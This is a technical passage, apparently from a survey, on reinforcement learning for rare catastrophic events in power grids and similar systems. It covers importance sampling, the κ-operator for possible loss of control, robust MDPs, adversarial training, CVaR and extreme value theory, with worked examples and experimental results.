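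The first tests used small random problems with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which had a probability of 0.001 per step. For every step the new algorithm took, ordinary learning got 2,300, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event, but its estimates were still worse. The new algorithm did about as well as an older method that needs full control over the simulator's probabilities.

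Their larger test was a telecommunications network linking ten cities. Its nine links formed a tree, so losing any one cut the network in two. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised this rate to about once in 54 days. The algorithm's estimate of the network's value settled quickly, whereas the estimate from ordinary learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same answer. Speed mattered because each episode covered ten years and the simulator had to reroute traffic for every day. However, the algorithm only evaluated a fixed rule for building the network and did not look for a better one.

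Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, went further by improving the policy and choosing the training conditions together. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It simulates an episode under altered conditions and uses the weighted result to improve the policy.
2. It adjusts the conditions to make the next gradient estimate less noisy.

The designer specifies which conditions the simulator can vary, such as wind speed, but does not need to know which of them lead to disaster.

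One algorithm that adjusts how often it simulates rare conditions was tested on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. If episodes were equally long in both landscapes, that 1% would account for 91% of the average penalty. The algorithm came to simulate the rare landscape 80–90% of the time and learned to handle it. Ordinary policy gradient improved only on the normal landscape, so its overall average penalty hardly changed.

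Extra practice on the rare landscape slowed learning on the normal one when the car could detect which landscape it was in. Without that information, the skills carried over and the algorithm soon caught up. The algorithm also learned to keep a simulated robot arm away from a wall that was occasionally close by, which ordinary policy gradient failed to do.

Huge penalties disrupt training even when the controller encounters them often enough, because a step size that suits ordinary penalties is far too large for ones 1,000 times bigger. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore scaled the step size separately for each parameter. They tested their method on small tasks and aimed for the best average reward, so it would still choose a risky action if that action had the highest average reward.

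### Where the correction breaks down

Long episodes are difficult to reweight because importance weights multiply at every step. Suppose a power line has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step and training raises this to one in 1,000. Over a 2,016-step week, an episode with no failures has a weight of about 6.1, and one with five failures has a weight of about 0.00006. The 13% of simulated weeks with no failures carry 82% of the total weight, so the other 87% contribute little.

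Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, address this problem in telecommunication queues. They use machine learning to estimate one ratio for each state, rather than multiplying weights along the whole path. The ratio compares how often the system is in that state in reality and in the altered simulation. Their method outperformed classic importance sampling in simulations, but it estimates the probability of rare events and does not train a controller.

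*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies disasters that arise from random variation in an agent's own actions. Its method alters the model's parameters to make such events more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. For events rarer than one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings where its estimates could best be checked. An earlier paper, *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), used a learned adversary to find failures and estimate their probability, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods it was compared with. Better estimates can reveal a fragile controller, but fixing it still requires retraining.

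Every version of the correction needs the true probability. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 episodes and the designer assumes once in 10,000, its weight is ten times too small. The action that gains 1 and risks 5,000 then appears to gain 0.5 per episode on average, when it actually loses 4. Frank and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could learn the rate from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that designers do not know the real distribution of conditions and can only approximate the simulator's. Attacks may have no stable rate, because attackers can respond to the controller.

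The simulator must also be able to produce the event. If its generators never disconnect on high voltage, oversampling cannot produce a cascade like the one in Spain in 2025. Klima and colleagues' κ-operator works without simulating the event, but the designer still has to supply the probability of losing control.

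## Adding the chance of losing control to the value update

Ordinary Q-learning values each state as if the controller will make the next decision, and make it well. With the κ-operator, Klima and colleagues instead assume a probability q (written in their paper as a variant of the letter κ) that someone or something else makes the decision at each step. In the simplest version, an attacker picks the most damaging action.

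### The modified update

In Q-learning, the new evidence after each step is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Now suppose the controller keeps control in s′ with probability 1 − q, and an attacker takes over with probability q. The controller would choose the action with the highest Q-value and the attacker the one with the lowest, so the expected value of the next state is:

value of s′ = (1 − q) × max Q(s′, a′) + q × min Q(s′, a′)

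Using this in place of the maximum gives the new rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ ( (1 − q) max Q(s′, a′) + q min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

The next-state value can also be written as max − q × (max − min), so the update subtracts q times the gap between the values of the state's best and worst actions. A state where all actions are about equally good keeps nearly all of its value, while a state where one wrong switch would cause a blackout loses much more.

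Suppose a controller can take a short route or a detour. Both give the same immediate reward, and future rewards are not discounted. The short route leads to a state whose best and worst Q-values are −10 and −110, while the detour leads to one where they are −14 and −16.

| q | Value after short route | Value after detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −14 | Short route |
| 0.01 | −11 | −14.02 | Short route |
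| 0.041 | −14.1 | −14.08 | About equal |
| 0.1 | −20 | −14.2 | Detour |

The switch happens when −10 − 100q = −14 − 2q, which gives q = 4/98, or about 0.041. The example keeps the four Q-values fixed, but in training they would fall as q rose, because each includes the chance of losing control at every later step.

The controller can learn this without experiencing an attack. During training, it explores by sometimes picking an action at random. Some of those actions turn out badly, and their Q-values reflect the consequences. The update operator reuses these Q-values to estimate what an attacker could do. Apart from q, which the designer supplies, everything the update needs comes from ordinary experience.

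The controller still has to learn how harmful bad actions are. If training never reaches the state where one wrong switch causes a blackout, the lowest Q-value in that state is only a guess. A robot that has four possible moves and acts at random 10% of the time tries any particular bad move about once in 40 visits to a state. A grid controller with 65,000 actions and the same exploration rate would try a particular bad action about once in 650,000 visits.

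### Other ways to lose control

The general form of the operator allows any number of possible controllers, each with its own policy and its own probability of being in charge:

value of s = sum over controllers of (probability of being in charge × average Q-value of the actions that controller would take in s)

A random hardware failure, for example, can be modeled as a controller that picks every action with equal probability. Suppose the state after the short route has four actions, with Q-values of −10, −12, −12 and −110, which average −36. If an attacker takes over 2% of the time and a random failure occurs 5% of the time, the state's value is 0.93 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−110) + 0.05 × (−36) = −13.3. The probabilities can depend on the state, so a designer could make failures more likely during a storm.

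All these controllers can share one set of Q-values because the attacker's goal is the opposite of the real controller's. An intruder with other aims, such as a thief who wants to divert cargo without stopping the trains, needs a separate set. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018), outlines how to learn several sets from the same experience.

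The two-agent form covers systems that two controllers run together. It assumes that they share a reward, communicate freely during training and never both lose control at once. Each loses control with probability q/2:

value of s = (1 − q) × max max Q + (q/2) × min₁ max₂ Q + (q/2) × min₂ max₁ Q

Here min₁ max₂ means that an attacker chooses agent 1's action to do the most damage, given that agent 2 then makes the best of it. Suppose each agent runs one substation and can either regroup its connections or leave them alone, with these joint Q-values:

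| | East leaves alone | East regroups |
|---|---|---|
| West regroups | −10 | −20 |
| West leaves alone | −60 | −30 |

The best joint choice is worth −10. If an attacker controls West, the most damaging action is to leave the connections alone, and East's best response is to regroup, which gives −30. If the attacker controls East, the result is −20. With q = 0.1, the state is worth −9 − 1.5 − 1 = −11.5.

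This assumes that the healthy agent can respond within the same step. Klima and colleagues describe an attacker who moves last, which would rule out such a response, and the formula in their 2018 paper holds the healthy agent to its planned action. East would then leave its connections unchanged, the attack on West would yield −60, and the state would be worth −13. The 2018 formula is the safer choice for two control rooms that learn of each other's problems only after a delay.

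### Why the estimates settle

A change to the Q-learning update could make the estimates drift or oscillate forever. Klima and colleagues prove that the estimates converge in two cases.

In the first case, q shrinks to zero during training, and the method ends up with the same Q-values as ordinary Q-learning. This is because the two updates differ by at most γ × q × the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions, which also shrinks to zero. A designer could therefore start with a cautious controller and gradually make it less cautious without changing the final Q-values.

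In the second case, q stays fixed and the method converges to different Q-values, which are correct for a world where the assumed attacker takes over with probability q. This proof relies on *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996), which identifies the replacements for the maximum that keep learning stable. The replacement must never enlarge the difference between two sets of estimates.

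Taking a maximum meets this condition. If matching entries in two sets differ by at most 5, the two maxima also differ by at most 5. The same holds for the minimum and for any weighted average of the two. For example, if one set has best and worst values of −10 and −110 and the other has −13 and −105, the mixed values at q = 0.1 are −20 and −22.2, which differ by 2.2. Multiplying by a discount factor below 1 then shrinks the difference in every round, so all starting guesses converge to the same answer.

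Like the proof for ordinary Q-learning, these proofs do not cover neural networks. They also assume a learning rate that falls over time and a discount factor below 1. The experiments used no discounting, and the main tests of trained controllers kept the learning rate at 0.1, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to these experiments. Learning can converge without discounting on tasks that always end, but proving this requires a separate argument.

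### Tests on Cliff Walking and Puddle World

Klima and colleagues tested the operator on two grid worlds, toy problems unrelated to power grids in which a robot moves between squares on a board.

In Cliff Walking, the robot travels along the edge of a cliff to reach its goal. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and returns the robot to the start. The standard board has 48 squares. In Puddle World, one agent moves the robot up or down, and another moves the same robot left or right. Stepping into a puddle carries a penalty of 100.

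The comparison included ordinary Q-learning and two related algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA. SARSA values the next state by the action the controller actually takes there, even if that action is random exploration. Expected SARSA uses the average over all the actions the controller might take. With 10% exploration, this average is 0.9 × the best Q-value + 0.1 × the average Q-value, which is the general κ-operator with a 10% chance of random failure. Expected SARSA is a demanding baseline because it already learns to avoid states where a random action is harmful. Klima and colleagues built κ-versions of both Q-learning and Expected SARSA.

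The first experiment measured performance during training, with q set to 0.1. In one setting the robot always moved as intended, in another it moved at random 10% of the time, and in the third an attacker chose its move 10% of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ-versions did better than the other algorithms, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

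The second experiment is closer to the problem of rare events. Every algorithm trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and was then tested for 50,000 episodes in which an attacker took over with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 per step. The κ-versions were given the true probability. In Puddle World, the κ-version of Q-learning did best across the whole range. Even at 0.001, it found a path that was as short as ordinary Q-learning's but further from the puddles.

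The results were weaker in Cliff Walking, where the κ-versions compared well overall but did no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA at some attack rates. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the board, which has few paths that are both safe and short. An operator that favors safer routes cannot help much when there are hardly any, and the same would apply to a power grid with no spare lines.

In the third experiment, the κ-versions trained with q = 0.1 but faced a range of other attack rates. They still beat the other algorithms in most cases in Puddle World and performed about as well as SARSA in Cliff Walking, although SARSA's results varied widely between runs.

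The 2018 paper shows more clearly how a wrong guess about the attack rate hurts performance. It used a similar puddle board with a penalty of 1,000 and 200,000 training episodes. With q = 0.01, the κ-version of Q-learning beat the other algorithms at attack rates up to 0.05, five times the assumed rate. With q = 0.1, it learned a path of eight steps, compared with six for q = 0.01 or less, and beat the others only at attack rates of 0.1 and above. The two extra steps reduce the return by 2 in every episode. With a penalty of 1,000, they are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of hitting a puddle by at least about 0.2 percentage points per episode, which they don't do when attacks are rare.

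### Earlier and parallel methods

Chris Gaskett had already combined the maximum and minimum in β-pessimistic Q-learning, proposed in 2003, in which a number β sets how much weight the worst action receives. Klima and colleagues call their basic method comparable to Gaskett's and present the κ-operator as a generalisation that can also handle other kinds of failure and several agents. In a survey of safe RL, García and Fernández (2015) place Gaskett's method among those that change the objective to account for the worst outcome.

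*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mix to correct overestimation instead. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it favours estimates with large positive errors, and adding some of the minimum offsets this. The algorithm adjusts the weight as it learns. However, the minimum tends to be too low. With thousands of actions and a neural network, the lowest Q-value may reflect estimation error more than an unusually bad action, and the κ-operator would then make the controller avoid safe states.

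Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, assumes an opponent that has its own set of actions and acts at every step. The controller learns the policy that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply. This suits a patrol facing an intruder who is always present, while the κ-operator suits a controller that normally works but that an attacker occasionally takes over. The κ-operator also takes less computation because it needs only the highest and lowest Q-values, whereas minimax-Q has to solve a small optimisation problem at every update to find the best way of randomising its actions.

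The closest work in deep learning is *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), which appeared in the same year as the κ-operator and studied two kinds of interference with simulated robots. In the probabilistic version, an adversary replaces the controller's action with probability α, as in the κ-operator. In the noisy version, the adversary always has partial influence, and the robot carries out (1 − α) × the controller's action + α × the adversary's. The first resembles a sudden push, and the second resembles a robot being heavier than expected. Tessler et al. also showed that the probabilistic version is a special case of the robust decision process (covered in the next section), in which the controller plans for the worst model in a given set.

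Robot movements are continuous, so the worst action can't be found by checking each one in turn. Tessler and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to find it. In most of their tasks, both versions did better than the same algorithm without an adversary, whether or not there were disturbances. They chose their settings on one task, a hopping robot, where the probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. With similar settings, this version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the controller to learn the task.

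Another of their results bears on the main attraction of the κ-operator, which is that it can learn about an attack without experiencing one. When they trained with the adversary in the update only, so that it never actually moved the robot, the probabilistic version lost its advantage. The advantage returned only when the adversary also acted during training. This was one experiment on simulated robots, but it suggests that learning about an attack without experiencing it may be harder with neural networks than with a table. One plausible reason is that a table holds a tested value for each bad action, whereas a network has to extrapolate to states that only an adversary would bring about.

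### Later work

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, use the same equation as the κ-operator and calculate how much training it needs. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible result after roughly S × A × H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, if ε is small. Ordinary RL needs about as many, so allowing for an attacker need not require much more data. But the number of episodes grows with S and A, and a real transmission grid has too many states and actions for the guarantee to be useful.

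Their algorithm learned faster than Klima's on Cliff Walking and pole balancing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the newer algorithm builds a model of the environment and replans after each episode, while Klima's corrects one entry at a time. The newer algorithm also lets the adversary act during training. The gains in pole balancing suggest that the failure Tessler and colleagues found there came from their settings or algorithm rather than the idea itself.

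The two-agent κ-operator assumes that an attacker is equally likely to attack either agent. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, instead let the attacker choose the most damaging target. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, also drops q and values every state as if an attack were under way. The designer specifies only how many agents the attacker can control.

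The experiments tested RoM-Q on two connected computers that receive tasks and can process them or pass them on. Each could hold three tasks, and an overflow cost 100. Ordinary Q-learning kept both computers nearly full, since processing tasks costs money, and its performance dropped sharply once attacks occurred in more than 10% of steps. RoM-Q kept the queues short. It earned the most under every type of attack tested, and slightly less than Q-learning when there were no attacks. The experiments compared RoM-Q with Q-learning and minimax-Q but not with the κ-operator.

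This test is the closest of these to an infrastructure network, but it has only two nodes. At each learning step, RoM-Q solves an optimisation problem for every possible set of targets. With two machines and one attacker there are two sets, but with 100 substations and three attackers there are 161,700. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* studies the same threat in more general games, where the agents need not share a goal, and proves that a robust solution exists.

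*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun et al., 2025) makes the timing of failures part of the learning problem. During training, a program called the Switcher chooses which agent fails and when. It receives a fixed penalty for each failure, so it learns to cause failures when they do the most harm. In a simulated road junction, it concentrated them at crossings and at the points where cars enter or leave. Without the penalty, the Switcher can cause failures everywhere, which tends to make the agents overcautious. The method raised final performance by up to 116.7% in a combat game and 44.6% in a food-gathering task. However, it loses the κ-operator's main advantage because the agents have to experience the failures.

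Another variant accounts for bad luck instead of bad actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) samples two possible next states and mixes the average of their values with the worse value. In a job-assignment problem, this lowered the average result by about 0.7% and the standard deviation by about 4%. The approach can include events that the controller's actions would not cause, such as a storm, but only if they appear in the samples, and two samples will almost never include a one-in-a-million event.

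### From grid worlds to infrastructure

The attack rates in Klima's experiments are very high for a power grid. At five-minute steps, a probability q of 0.001 means losing control about every three and a half days, and 0.2 means every 25 minutes. An event that happens once in ten years has a q of about one in a million.

At that rate, the detour in the earlier example is almost never worthwhile. It costs 4 more than the short route each time. Ten years contain about 1.05 million five-minute steps, so always taking the detour adds about 4.2 million to the cost. This is worthwhile only if losing control on the short route would cost at least about 4 million, compared with 100 in the example.

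Common grid rewards contain no loss of that size. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, as in the earlier examples, a q of one in a million can change a Q-value by at most about 0.01, far less than the errors of a typical neural network. The designer therefore has to either add a realistic penalty for a blackout or set q far above its true value. In the second case, q becomes a setting for caution rather than a probability, and the 2018 results show that too much caution has drawbacks.

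Even with the right q and the right penalty, the controller still maximises expected reward, so the operator does not stop it from risking a disaster when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss.

The right value for q is uncertain. Utilities keep records of equipment failures, which give a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of such failures, but no comparable record exists for the hijacking of a learned grid controller.

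A more basic difficulty is that the operator assumes failures are independent from step to step. If the controller loses control now, its chance of losing control five minutes later is still q. Real failures last longer, as in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's alarms had been out for about 22 five-minute steps by the time the Sammis–Star line tripped. If failures were independent and q = 0.001, the probability of 22 in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁶.

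This affects which states look safe. A robot two squares from a cliff falls only if it makes two wrong moves in a row. If q is 0.1 and the steps are independent, the chance of two wrong moves in a row is 1%. If a loss of control carries over to the next step 90% of the time, the chance is 9%, and a controller trained as if the steps were independent would stay too close to the cliff. Klima and colleagues point out that the state could include who is in control, which would double the number of states. They leave attacks lasting several steps to future work. Making q depend on the state would help with failures that cluster in bad weather, but the controller would still assume that it regains control straight away.

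Finally, the attacker can use only the controller's own actions. This is a fair model of a hijacked control signal or a software fault, but it does not cover a storm that brings down two lines, or generators that disconnect on high voltage as they did in Spain, unless the controller could have caused the same thing. Shortening the list of actions makes this worse. Designers usually keep the helpful actions and drop the harmful ones, so the worst action left may be fairly mild, while an intruder with access to the substation would still have the full list.

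## Optimising for the worst case or the worst outcomes

The κ-operator models an attacker who can only misuse the controller's own actions. In a robust Markov decision process, an imagined opponent can affect the network itself, so the model can also represent a storm or a line that fails more often than the records suggest.

RL problems are usually written as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, rewards and a transition model. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. A robust Markov decision process replaces this model with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set, and the aim is to find the policy that performs best under whichever model in the set is worst for it.

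### Planning for the worst model in a set

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the objective as:

max over policies π of [ min over models P in the set of R(π, P) ]

Here R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if P is the true model. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out at about the same time how to solve this with a small change to the usual calculation of state values:

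V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

P(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for what follows action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose regrouping a substation leads to a state worth 96, unless a switch fails and causes a blackout worth 0. Redispatch always leads to a state worth 93. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the estimated chance of a switch failure is 1%, regrouping is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 96 = 95.1 and redispatch is worth 93.1, so an ordinary controller regroups. If the designer thinks the chance could be anything up to 5%, regrouping is worth only 91.3 in the worst case, so a robust controller chooses redispatch, as it would for any upper limit above about 3.1%.

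Like the κ-operator, robust planning still maximises an average, but it does so under a pessimistic model. If the set of models contained only the true one, the controller would take the action from the earlier example that gains 1 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5,000.

### Why the set has to be built state by state

The recursion finds the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This works only if the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, a property that Iyengar calls rectangularity. With rectangularity, a problem with 1,000 states, one action in each and two candidate models per state needs 2,000 checks per round. If the choices constrain one another, the opponent must pick a consistent combination from as many as 2^1,000.

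Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Grand-Clément presents a proof that, for general sets, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, which means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. In the proof, the controller has no decisions to make and earns a reward in only one state. The opponent tries to make visits to that state as rare as possible, and it would do best with a route that passes through every other state once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a route is already known to be NP-hard.

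Building the set state by state makes the calculation manageable but can make the controller too cautious. Suppose the chance p of strong wind is unknown but the same in the morning and the afternoon. Strong wind in the morning overloads an export line, and weak wind in the afternoon overloads an import line, each at a cost of 100. The expected total cost is 100p + 100(1 − p) = 100, whatever p is. A state-by-state opponent can set p to 1 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon, so the controller plans for a cost of 200.

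One alternative is to limit how often the opponent can intervene. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model that Grand-Clément describes, the transition probabilities can depart from the designer's best estimate at most k times in an episode. Adding a counter to the state makes the problem solvable again, but multiplies the number of states by k + 1. With k = 1, the model resembles the N-1 rule. The controller has to track how many departures have already happened, which is reasonable for a lost line but not for a failure rate that has risen undetected. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies another compromise, a single overall limit on the uncertainty across all states.

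### How large the set should be

Critics often object that robust planning gives up too much ordinary performance to guard against models that are almost certainly wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui partly shared this concern, warning that giving each probability its own interval can represent the statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

They calibrated the set by building it from data at a chosen confidence level. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy's real expected reward is no lower than its calculated worst case with at least 95% probability. This adds little computation, because finding the worst probabilities in such a set reduces to a search over a single number.

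A calibrated set can allow for a disaster that has never occurred. If an event is absent from n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 10,000 uneventful episodes, the limit is 0.0003. The action that gains 1 and might lose 5,000 then has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.0003 × 5,000 = −0.5, so a robust controller rejects it. After about 15,000 uneventful episodes, the controller would accept the action. The designer still has to include the disaster and the loss it would cause in the model. A set based on how well each model fits the data can include events that were never observed, but a relative-entropy set, which limits the distance from a reference model, can include them only if the reference model gives them some probability.

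Calibration gets harder as the problem grows. To be 95% sure that 1,000 such limits are all correct, a designer who divides the permitted error equally among them needs to be 99.995% sure of each one. Each limit then rises from 3/n to about 9.9/n. A real grid has far more than 1,000 combinations of states and actions, and data on most of them are scarce.

Robust planning can also be less cautious than existing practice. In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong designed a method for flying around storms when forecasts are poor. US forecasts at the time detected 28% of storms and had a false alarm rate of 75%, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration wanted at least 80% detection and a false alarm rate of at most 20%. Planners nevertheless treated predicted storm zones as closed, which left usable airspace empty and crowded the rest.

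The method instead counts how often past storms formed, persisted or cleared between weather updates, which came every 15 minutes. It builds the uncertainty set from those counts, at a confidence level such as 95%. An aircraft can then head towards a predicted storm and turn aside if the next update confirms it. Each additional storm doubles the number of weather states, so ten storms produce 1,024.

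### Training against a learned adversary

Nobody can list the plausible transition probabilities for every state of a large grid. Adversarial training replaces the explicit set with a second policy that learns to cause trouble. Pinto and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the adversary applied forces to simulated robots. The objective is:

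max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

The controller has parameters θ, the adversary has parameters θ′, and J is the controller's expected total reward when both act. Training alternates between improving the controller against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the new controller. The designer limits what the adversary can do, for example which lines it can disconnect and how often. These limits replace the uncertainty set, and loose limits make the controller too cautious in the same way.

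Adversarial training is attractive for rare events because the adversary searches for difficult situations, so the designer does not have to know in advance which ones lead to disaster. But the method does not use importance weights to correct for how rare these situations are in reality, so the controller learns to operate a network as if it were under constant attack.

The training may also never settle. Suppose one patrol guards two sites. If the adversary attacks site A, the patrol learns to guard A. The adversary then learns to attack B, the patrol moves to B, and the adversary returns to A. The stable solution is to guard each site half the time at random, but two policies that keep responding to each other's latest move can keep cycling without ever reaching it.

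Small updates do not necessarily solve this. In the game J = θ × θ′, each player has one parameter and the stable point is θ = θ′ = 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the stable point grows by about 0.5% per step. After 1,000 steps, they are about 145 times as far away as when they started. A smaller step size slows this drift but does not reverse it.

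Neural networks make matters worse because they give J many local peaks and valleys. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that earlier work found instability even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that alternating training is not guaranteed to converge, although the game-theory method behind it often works well in practice.

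Experiments have shown the same problem. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), an adversarially trained controller performed well under normal conditions but was often unstable during training. In some settings it lost control completely under worst-case disturbances, while controllers with a built-in stability guarantee stayed stable. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) compared adversarial training with a robust form of Q-learning on a small simulated taxi task. Robust Q-learning earned more reward, and its results varied less during training. But the Q-values for that task fit in a table, and adversarial training is mainly of interest for tasks too large for one.

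*UACER* (2025) describes one remedy, making the training tasks harder in stages, and proposes another, combining several Q-value estimates to stabilise learning. Pan and colleagues, whose grid experiments a later section covers, trained their controller against an adversary that had stopped learning. This removes the circling but prepares the controller for only that adversary's behaviour.

### Scoring a policy by its worst outcomes

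Robust planning and adversarial training change the conditions, then maximise average reward under them. Optimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) leaves the conditions unchanged and maximises average reward over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose policy A returns 100 with probability 99% and −5,000 with probability 1%, while policy B always returns 45. A's mean is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49, so a controller that maximises the average prefers A. The worst 5% of A's outcomes consist of the 1% that are disasters and another 4% that return 100. Their mean is:

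(0.01 × (−5,000) + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = −920

The worst 5% of B's outcomes average 45, so CVaR prefers B.

The calculation has to use exactly 5% of the probability. A common shortcut averages every outcome at or below the 5% quantile, the value that separates the worst 5% from the rest. For A that value is 100, so the shortcut includes every outcome and returns the ordinary mean of 49. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give a general definition that avoids this problem by averaging the quantiles themselves:

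CVaR = (1 / w) × the integral of the quantiles over the worst share w

Unlike a robust controller, a controller that uses CVaR can reject a gamble even when its exact odds are known. The worst 5% of outcomes for the action that gains 1 but might lose 5,000 average −9. Not taking the action scores 0, so the controller rejects it.

CVaR can be too cautious as well. Choosing B over A costs 4 per episode on average, much like an insurance premium. But the operator can set the level of caution openly, by choosing the share:

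| Worst share counted | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5,000 | 45 | B |
| 5% | −920 | 45 | B |
| 50% | −2 | 45 | B |
| 100% | 49 | 45 | A |

In this case, the preferred policy changes when the share of worst outcomes counted reaches about 93%, so operators who disagree about whether to count the worst 5% or the worst half would still choose the same policy.

All these figures assume that the probabilities are known, but a controller in training has to estimate the tail from its own episodes. Suppose it tries policy A for 200 episodes, so that the worst 5% are the worst ten. If two of these are disasters, which is the expected number, the CVaR estimate is −920. If only one is, the estimate is −410, which is too high but still leads the controller to choose B. If there are no disasters, the worst ten episodes all return 100, and A has the better estimated CVaR by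 a wide margin. The chance of seeing no disasters is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If disasters occurred once in 10,000 episodes, that chance would be 98%.

Optimising CVaR corrects an objective that gives too little weight to disasters, but it doesn't help find disasters that are missing from the data. It also makes learning noisier, because most episodes no longer contribute. If the objective counts only the worst 0.1% of episodes, only one episode in a batch of 1,000 is used.

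### Extrapolating beyond observed losses

Extreme value theory tries to estimate the size and frequency of very large losses from merely large ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The version that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use first picks a high threshold u. It then fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed u:

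probability that the excess is greater than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how large the excesses typically are. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rare. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential curve and the probability falls quickly. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that losses have an upper limit. The fitted curve then gives an estimate of CVaR:

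CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

Here s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share that CVaR counts.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 simulated weeks have a loss above 100, and the fitted scale is 50. The estimates depend heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Mean of the worst one in 1,000 | Mean of the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 690 |
| 0.2 | 530 | 2,600 |
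| 0.4 | 970 | 15,800 |

About ten of the 10,000 weeks fall in the worst 1 in 1,000, so the data provide some check on the middle column. The data probably include no weeks from the worst one in a million, where a modest error in ξ changes the answer severalfold.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, trained policies on such estimates, and these policies did better than those from common methods that use only the observed losses. Their algorithm adjusts one policy parameter at a time to see how the estimated risk changes, which is too slow for a large neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin avoided this problem by calculating the effect of all the parameters together.

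They tested the result on a financial task. A trader has sold an option that becomes expensive if a share price rises from 100 to above 140, and can adjust a protective holding of the share once a day for 63 days. The simulated price occasionally jumps upwards. Two neural networks with the same design and training data learned to minimise the mean of the worst 0.1% of losses. One used the observed losses directly and the other used extreme value theory.

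On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two performed almost identically, with the same mean result. The researchers then tested them on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%:

| Loss on the extreme paths | Observed losses only | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The mean loss on these paths fell by 43%. Because they make up only one path in 1,000, the improvement changes the overall mean by less than 0.01, so an ordinary test would hardly detect it. The advantage held for training sets of between 50,000 and 400,000 paths. Even the smallest set would contain about 50 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, so the experiment shows that the method helps when disasters are scarce but does not show whether it helps when the training data contain none.

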